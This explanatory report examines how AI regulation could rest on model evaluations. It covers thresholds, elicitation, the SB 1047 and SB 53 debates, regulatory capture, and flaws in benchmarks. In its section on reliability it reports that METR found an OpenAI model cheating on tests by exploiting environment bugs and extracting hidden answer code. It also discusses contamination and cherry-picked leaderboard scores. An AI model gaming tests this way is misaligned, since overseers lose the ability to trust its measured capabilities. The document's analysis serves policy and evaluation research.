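# Basing AI regulation on scientific evaluations made with industry and academia: the case for it, the institutions, and the risk of regulatory capture

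## What does it mean to base AI rules on evaluations?

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test of what the system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Many governments want to base their rules for advanced AI on these tests, so that a company's duties depend on what its model can do. The rules mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the developers that train and release them. Developers know these models better than anyone else, so governments usually design the tests with help from them and from academic researchers.

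The idea reached heads of government in the autumn of 2023. A week before Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), complained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and said nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead he announced a state testing body, the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). He repeated the homework remark when the summit closed on 2 November, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The same day, ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and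 OpenAI backed a statement on testing, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023). Under the statement, developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments agreed to see that outsiders also test the models, before and after release.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the Institute, states that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, that the Institute is not a regulator, and that it takes no responsibility for release decisions. The Institute was meant to end companies' assessment of their own models, but the paper acknowledges that its work depends on the companies giving it access to those models. The paper also raises the possibility of borrowing company staff.

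That dependence raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Whether companies can help make the tests without controlling the rules depends largely on which part of the work they do, because getting from a test to a rule involves many separate choices.

### Tests, thresholds and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some other evaluations have no fixed task list. In red-teaming, for example, testers improvise attacks on a model to find where it fails.

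Tests also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. A safeguard test measures how much effort an outsider needs to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it. Relying on only one of these results can lead people to misjudge a model. For example, a model may be able to write working malicious software, refuse nearly every plain request for it, and comply after an afternoon of disguised requests.

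Scores also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. This work is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report what AI can do, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim only about a testing set-up. The study cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in which changing the elicitation on some multi-step tasks affected the results much more than changing the model version did.

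A threshold is a test result or other measured value at which a duty or restriction begins to apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with such thresholds, in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release.

An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard, and may include model tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even rigorous tests of a model cannot replace an audit. A test score would not show that a thief had stolen the model from a poorly guarded server, that staff had used it inside the company for months before any release, or that managers had pressed the safety team to sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies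 or would like to, so the paper is partly a case for their own work, but its point about test scores still holds.

### Six decisions between a test and a rule

A test result doesn't create a duty by itself. Somebody has to decide which risk to measure, which test to use for it, how to elicit and score the model's performance, where to set the threshold, what follows when a model crosses it, and who checks the result. An example with an invented rule and invented figures shows what each decision involves. Suppose a legislature requires stronger safeguards before the release of any model that can complete 30 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks.

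The legislature first has to choose a risk to address, such as criminals with little training using AI to break into hospitals and mid-sized firms. Foreign intelligence services would pose a different risk, because they already employ skilled hackers and would use a model differently. Someone must also decide how much of the risk society will accept, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to do so. Older industries have public limits. American aviation guidance, for example, holds that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. By 2024, three frontier AI developers had published thresholds for capabilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but according to Koessler and colleagues, no regulator had yet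 used a capability threshold.

The next step is to choose a test that will stand for the risk. In the invented case, a university group builds twenty imitation company networks, and a model completes an attack if it gets from one employee's laptop to control of the main server. A government security agency, which has secret knowledge of real attacks, could have built the networks instead, as could a private evaluator or a developer. Actual laws tend to leave the choice of test open. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it names no benchmark or metric. The American standards agency NIST also calls for documented tests without specifying what would be sufficient. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, attribute this restraint to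 the speed of the field, which would soon make a prescribed test obsolete. They also see a drawback, because in Europe the companies bound by the legal duty are left to decide what it means in practice.

Any such test is a proxy, and some critics doubt that a proxy based on the model alone can work. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that harm arises from a model in combination with a particular use, so regulators who rely on tests before release may look for it in the wrong place. For example, a good score on the imitation networks overstates the danger to a well-run firm if no defender is watching those networks, but understates it if real criminals mostly use the model to write convincing emails to the firm's accountant.

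Technical choices about elicitation and scoring can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the model succeeds on any one network with probability *p* = 0.1 per attempt, and that attempts are independent. Testers who allow one attempt should expect it to complete 2 of the 20 networks, or 10 per cent. If they allow *k* attempts and count any success, the probability of success on each network is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten attempts that is 0.65, so they should expect it to complete 13 of the 20. The same model is therefore far below the 30 per cent threshold with one attempt and far above it with ten. Testers must also decide how to score the attempts, including whether to give credit for an attack that gets most of the way. Scoring can also contain errors. El Filali and Bedar describe tasks whose instructions leave out a file location that the grading program later expects,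 so the score partly measures guesswork.

The developer is well placed to draw out its own model's capabilities, since it knows the model's quirks and can switch off the refusals, but it also has a commercial reason to stop early. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave half marks to one developer's promise to use prompting, further training and software tools to avoid "underestimating model capabilities". The policy named these methods but never tied them to the effort a real attacker might make, and the invented rule would need that comparison.

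Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure for setting the threshold. The regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, for instance how far the yearly chance of a certain amount of damage may rise. Experts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm, and use it to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would pass the tolerable limit. That level becomes the threshold. In the invented case, the experts might put the danger point at 50 per cent of the networks, and the legislature might choose 30 so as to have some warning. Fixing the figure in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once its product is finished, that the risk is acceptable after all. But the estimates behind the figure are weak, and Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them. A precise figure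 like 30 per cent can obscure how many guesses it rests on. Developers, or academics who rely on developers' data, will often supply those guesses and so have a large say in the threshold.

Somebody must also choose what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The developer might have to tell the regulator, run more tests, obtain permission or halt. In the invented rule, it must check the identity of customers who want help with security testing, and it must show that outside testers fail to trick the model into an attack after forty hours of trying. The second requirement is itself a test, of the model's safeguards, so somebody has to make the same decisions about it. A legislature or regulator can attach such consequences by law. Where the law attaches none, the developer sets them in its own policy. Britain is a clear example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power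 Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

Finally, somebody has to check the result. A developer can check its own result or pay a private evaluator to check it. A government body or university group can repeat the test if it has access to the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes recording, for every result, who ran the test, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest, and what material others can inspect. The invented rule could go further by having a public body confirm that the model being tested is the one customers will get, then rerun the test on five networks the developer has never seen.

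The political decisions governments make are hard to separate neatly from the technical decisions experts make about building and running tests. A model is less likely to succeed at a task if it gets fewer attempts, so a developer that controlled only the number of attempts could keep its model under a threshold the legislature had set carefully.

### Rules with other triggers

Evaluation results are an awkward trigger for legal duties, and there are simpler ones. The most familiar is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶. Developers can forecast the figure before training starts, and nobody has to argue about whether testers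 drew out a model's full abilities. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Training compute also misses later gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how a model can become more capable by using more compute while it answers questions. Koessler and colleagues therefore want to use training compute as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. The AI Act works roughly this way, since developers must evaluate models above its threshold.

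A rule can also apply only to companies above a certain revenue. Accountants can verify the figure, and small firms are spared requirements they could not meet. But revenue indicates whether a company can afford precautions, not whether its model needs them. A rule based only on revenue would exempt a small company even if its model completed all twenty of the simulated attacks.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish what it knows, such as its test results and safety policy. The government does not have to choose a threshold, and a company that publishes an alarming result has still complied in full. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports disclosure but also recommends outside assessment, because developers can disclose only what they have found out, and they have not found out enough about such a new technology. Disclosure and evaluation work well together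 because other people can check a published test.

Under liability, a court orders the developer to pay after somebody has suffered harm, so nobody has to choose a proxy beforehand or defend a number like 30 per cent. The threat of damages may also make a company careful about risks that no test designer thought of. But a hospital that loses its records to an attack would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the developer had been careless, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the standard of care for frontier AI is still unsettled. Test results could help to settle it by giving a court evidence of what the developer knew and did before release. An evaluation rule would apply before the attack, but it would rely on a forecast that may be wrong, so its supporters have to say how good the forecast must be to justify a duty.

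## Should regulators wait for scientific evidence before they act?

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which raised the question of how good a forecast must be to justify regulation. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test those models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and to take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called these duties modest in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), because the largest developers had already made similar promises to governments.

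Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while holding large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He therefore wanted evidence short of an actual disaster, but he didn't describe it beyond calling for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

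Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress among the bill's opponents. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had explained her objections in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI causes discrimination and spreads misinformation. She also wrote that the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that did not yet exist, and that there were no standardised evaluations that developers could use to confirm that a model was capable of "critical harm".

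Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also thought that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Several prominent academics supported him, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

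Lofgren and Wiener counted different things as evidence. Lofgren wanted demonstrable harm, or at least a settled way of testing for it, while Wiener accepted developers' warnings, early tests and specialists' judgement.

### The case for a high standard of proof

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers, most of them computer scientists, made the academic case for demanding evidence in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard, and warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks. They did not define "highly committal". The term would presumably cover a law that required a government licence for every new model, but not one that required developers to report how much computing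 they used. SB 1047, which the researchers mentioned as an example of the lack of consensus, lay somewhere in between.

Bommasani and colleagues expected significantly more powerful and risky models soon, and wanted governments and researchers to build an early-warning system as soon as possible, which would test models in the laboratory and monitor them after release. They suggested that a registry of capable models might help. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. In a hypothetical trial, 4 per cent of untrained volunteers can work out a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 6 per cent can do it when they also have a chatbot. The chatbot accounts for the extra 2 percentage points, and a rule about chatbots would not affect the other 4.

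Their main practical idea was a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on what to do if it appeared. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembled the "if-then commitments" that several AI safety researchers were already promoting. In one example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. Until a model reaches the trigger, the developer only has to have a plan and keep testing, so the scheme should impose little burden if sceptics are right that the danger won't appear.

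Someone still has to make companies follow the plan. Transformer described three positions: leave the commitments voluntary, require companies to write their own and follow them, or have the government write them. Its commentator preferred the second, roughly the approach of SB 1047, because competing companies are tempted to break voluntary promises and nobody yet knew enough to write specific triggers into law.

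### The reply: the evidence is biased

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the fullest case against waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that requiring a high standard of proof for rules that would bring information to light makes that proof harder to obtain. They also think the existing evidence is systematically biased, so a policymaker who relies on it alone will keep overlooking the same kinds of harm.

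One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but Microsoft had no commercial reason to write one.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot a model making openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which takes far more effort to detect. Benchmarks that are simple enough for everyone to use are often poor measures of effects on society. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's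 general ability.

Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and whose good record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But those warnings were evidence of danger, and the mistake was to let a clean record outweigh them. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Casper and colleagues draw, which is that tests and engineering analysis should be taken seriously as evidence. Many supporters of evidence-based policy would accept that.

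Casper and colleagues also point out that AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, so they may miss harms elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Many researchers also have ties to the companies that regulation would affect. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and companies also fund many university researchers. These backgrounds and ties affect which questions researchers ask, though they don't make any particular finding false.

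The most serious charge is that calls for more evidence can delay regulation. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted doubtful science and insisted that there was too little evidence to act. To show the resemblance to the debate over AI, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess the source. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

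The exercise is a little unfair to Lofgren. In her earlier letter to Wiener, she wrote an almost identical passage about the open release of models and supported it with a new federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The same sentence can also be reasonable in one dispute and evasive in another, depending on what people already know. Companies have used calls for more research as a tactic, but a legislator can't tell from that history whether a particular person making such a call is doing the same.

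### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They concede that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban may do harm. But they think uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, since these rules address ignorance.

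"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen goals for process regulation. A government could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, and have an independent third party also assess them and report what access it had. Developers could also have to document their security and shutdown procedures, report serious incidents promptly, and not punish whistleblowers. They would give the authorities the full documents and publish redacted versions. By the paper's count in February 2025, Britain and the United States each fully met only one goal, the creation of a government AI institute, while the EU met most of them.

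The distinction also changes the argument about compute thresholds, which Newsom had criticised in his veto. A badly placed threshold can do real damage if crossing it leads to a ban, but if crossing it leads only to registration, Casper and colleagues argue, the worst result is that some company does unnecessary paperwork.

They consider two objections. The first is that fifteen requirements would burden developers. They answer that process rules generally cost much less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. The second is that the information gathered will later justify stricter rules or lawsuits. They agree that it might, but only if it persuades people to act, and they see no reason to keep a democratic society from learning facts about the products it uses.

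The second answer is convincing if process rules can be separated from substantive ones, but the two overlap more than it assumes. One of the fifteen goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A developer that fell behind could then lose a lawsuit, so the duty to document would become, in effect, a duty to be about as careful as the others. A requirement to complete an outside assessment before release can also delay a product for weeks. In SB 1047, the duty to test was a process rule, while the duty to take reasonable steps against dangerous capabilities was closer to a substantive one. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, weak evidence might have justified removing or softening the second duty, but it was a poor reason to reject the duty to test.

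### The authors' company ties

Casper and colleagues also alleged undisclosed conflicts of interest in the 2024 article, writing that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations it did not mention. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had helped found companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. The article listed only academic institutions. An update in October 2024 added a note that several authors had further affiliations and were expressing personal views, but it didn't name the companies.

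Readers would want to know about these ties before weighing advice on whether to regulate. The ties don't show that the advice was wrong, and some of it, such as the proposals on transparency, would have created duties for the same companies. The omission matters most for the phrase "highly committal", which the authors never defined. Readers had to trust the authors' judgement about which rules needed strong proof, and a financial interest could influence that judgement without being noticed, even by the person who has it.

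In July 2025 Bommasani and nineteen others, many of whom had also written the first article, published a successor in *Science* that was more open about company ties. Its acknowledgements list such ties for at least eight of the twenty, including part-time work at Meta, consulting for the chip-maker Nvidia and the executive chairmanship of Databricks.

### What changed in 2025

The *Science* article put much more weight on producing evidence. It discussed the "evidence dilemma", a term from the 2025 edition of the international scientific report on AI safety. If governments act early, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, and if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprotected when the harm comes. The article concluded that policymakers should not remain idle. It also acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies and that fossil fuel companies had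 misled the public despite internal reports predicting severe harm. Bommasani also acknowledged, in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance.

Their proposals cover AI models both before and after release. Before release, governments should encourage developers to test a model and let trusted outsiders test it too. Developers and outsiders should then both publish the test conditions, such as how much time and access the outsiders had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to report bad results. After release, governments should collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for attacks on critical infrastructure. Researchers who probe a model in good faith should have legal protection, because breaking through its safeguards usually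 violates the developer's terms of service, even when the purpose is to find faults. Major developers should also disclose more about their safety practices, both to governments and to the public.

Marginal risk remained part of the plan, and it led to the suggestion that governments also tighten controls on firms that sell the materials needed to make biological weapons. A criminal still has to buy those materials, so such controls can reduce the danger even if the AI model turned out to add no risk.

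The article ended with if-then protocols, which map evidence to responses in advance and which governments already use in areas like disaster policy. But it left the details to future work and proposed no specific trigger for AI. Nearly a year earlier, Transformer had challenged supporters of evidence-based regulation to propose such triggers, and suggested that anyone who refused might be trying to prevent regulation.

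By mid-2025, both camps wanted more disclosure, outside testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They had also been talking to each other. Casper and colleagues thanked Bommasani for discussions, and the *Science* paper cited theirs.

They still disagreed about how much governments should require. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to be able to require independent risk assessments, whereas the *Science* paper called on them to "incentivize" testing before release and proposed requirements mainly for disclosure. They also disagreed about compute thresholds, which Casper and colleagues defended as good enough for process rules and the *Science* paper described as a "fraught" proxy.

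People disagree more deeply about what must happen before a government may impose a costly rule. Marginal risk is a useful subject of research, but some people have made understanding it a condition for acting. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. If a harm has never occurred, governments have to rely on experiments and forecasts to understand its risk, and a determined opponent can always ask for another experiment. Such a condition needs a point at which the evidence is enough, which a concrete if-then trigger would provide.

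### California's second attempt

In September 2024, after the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. All three later co-wrote the *Science* article, which disclosed Li's position at World Labs and Cuéllar's seat on the board of Inflection AI. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers.

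*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any bill, but it broadened what counts as evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials. AI has no comparable science of evaluation, so the report also counts simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the history of other technologies. It explicitly includes predictions of harm as well as harm that has already occurred. On Lofgren's narrower view, a cyberattack that no model had yet carried out was a hypothetical risk, but under the report's definition a legislature could cite test results to argue that the danger was well supported.

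Wiener meanwhile wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces parts of it to the expert report and cites the legislature's concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Lawmakers had therefore accepted the kind of risk Lofgren called hypothetical as a reason to legislate, although they chose lighter duties.

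SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the final bill. It also strengthens protection for employees who report violations. SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against the misuse of their models, with larger penalties. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and developers are not liable for what others do with their models. The law California passed is almost entirely what Casper and colleagues call process regulation.

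The final bill was also weaker than its earlier drafts. Business and technology groups had opposed it unless it was amended, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, leaving a state department to make annual recommendations to the legislature. A small company may have good reason to fear the cost of an audit, so these changes do not show that the opponents were acting in bad faith. But the audits would have let outsiders regularly check what developers publish, which was the "verify" part of the "trust but verify" approach that the expert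 report recommended.

### When the company holds the evidence

When a company controls most of the evidence about its model, a regulator who demands evidence before acting shouldn't treat silence as a sign of safety. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a probability *r* that the model is dangerous, and a probability *q* that the public will find out if it is. Assume for simplicity that there are no false alarms. If nobody reports a problem, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to *r*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *rq*). To use invented figures, if *r* is 20 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If the industry is secretive and *q* is only 10 per cent, it falls to about 18 per cent, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from the silence.

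*q* stays low if a company doesn't run the test, runs it without trying hard, or avoids writing down what it finds. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. Without a duty to investigate and keep records, a careful company can end up worse off in a lawsuit than one that never looked.

Developers sometimes publish alarming results. Wiener's reply to Lofgren relied partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements about weapons, and the *Science* article noted that both companies had reported rising risk from their recent models. So some evidence emerges even without regulation. But the public then depends on the companies that choose to speak, and a company that publishes little can benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

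Demanding scientific evidence before adopting a disclosure or testing rule is close to circular, because the regulator would need the information in order to justify asking for it. The demand is more reasonable for a costly substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, but much still depends on who has to supply the proof. Regulators of medicines require it from the company that wants to sell the drug, so a gap in the evidence delays the product. In the dispute over SB 1047, a gap delayed the rule instead, because opponents wanted the legislature to supply the proof.

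SB 53 partly corrects this. Developers must publish documents that they could previously keep private, but they may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the original for five years, which preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear. Readers of the published version still can't tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or a bad test result. Audits were one way to find out, but lawmakers removed them from the bill.

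## Are AI evaluations reliable enough to carry a legal rule?

A published test result helps a regulator only if it means what it appears to mean. A test must be even more reliable if a law attaches a duty to its score, because a company just above the threshold will dispute the score and a company just below it will want to stay there. In 2026, the results of several well-known AI tests depended heavily on choices that the headline figures did not show.

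### Scoring and set-up

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

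METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical law that requires a licence for any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
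| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Yes |

The model and its answers are identical in all three rows, so whether OpenAI needs a licence depends only on the scoring method. Both intervals also include 24 hours, so even a regulator who had settled on a scoring method couldn't be confident which side of the threshold Sol was on.

Each method has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats a trick as software engineering, although a regulator worried about hacking might consider the trick the more important finding. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It also believes the wording of the instructions can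 affect how often a model cheats, so testers can influence the result before they score anything.

The software around a model can matter just as much. A harness is the program that presents a test to the model and carries out its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

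The first, the Standard harness, gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer to let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. With the reasoning setting held constant, the choice of harness therefore changed the score by 36 to 45 percentage points.

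According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter score shows how well a model performs with the tools its developer made for it. A regulator should prefer the Standard score for ranking models, but should probably prefer the adapter score for judging what a determined criminal could do, because a criminal would use whatever features were available.

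Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examined a widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW acknowledged that it had printed the comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was still a large improvement, but the published comparison greatly exaggerated the gain.

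### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. The model is given a description of a fault and must fix the code, and hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having expert engineers remove defective problems from an older benchmark. Three of them reviewed each problem. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found material defects in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail unless the model guessed the name.

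That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the other 362 probably contain a smaller share of faults. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen test questions or answers during training. On one problem, its recorded reasoning included details from a later version of the software. The audit found signs of contamination in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each of which could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Faulty tasks had lowered scores while contamination raised them, and nobody could tell from a score how far the two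 errors cancelled out.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. Experienced engineers put the number at 249. Some tests rejected correct answers, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which would have alarmed a regulator who took it at face value.

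Benchmarks of difficult mathematics have the same problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. But *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in mathematical ability. A model that scored just below a legal threshold in May could have scored above it in June without having changed.

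These failures support the EU's decision not to name a benchmark in its AI Act. SWE-bench Verified lasted about eighteen months before its maker abandoned it. A regulator could replace a broken test faster than a legislature could amend a law, but somebody has to notice that the test is broken. In all three cases, the organisation that built or recommended the benchmark published the audit. Outsiders can find faults too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying answers from the projects' histories.

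### Choosing the best result

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

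Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed luck. Any one score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 per cent. On average, the best score is almost exactly two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that published it would make its model look better than it is.

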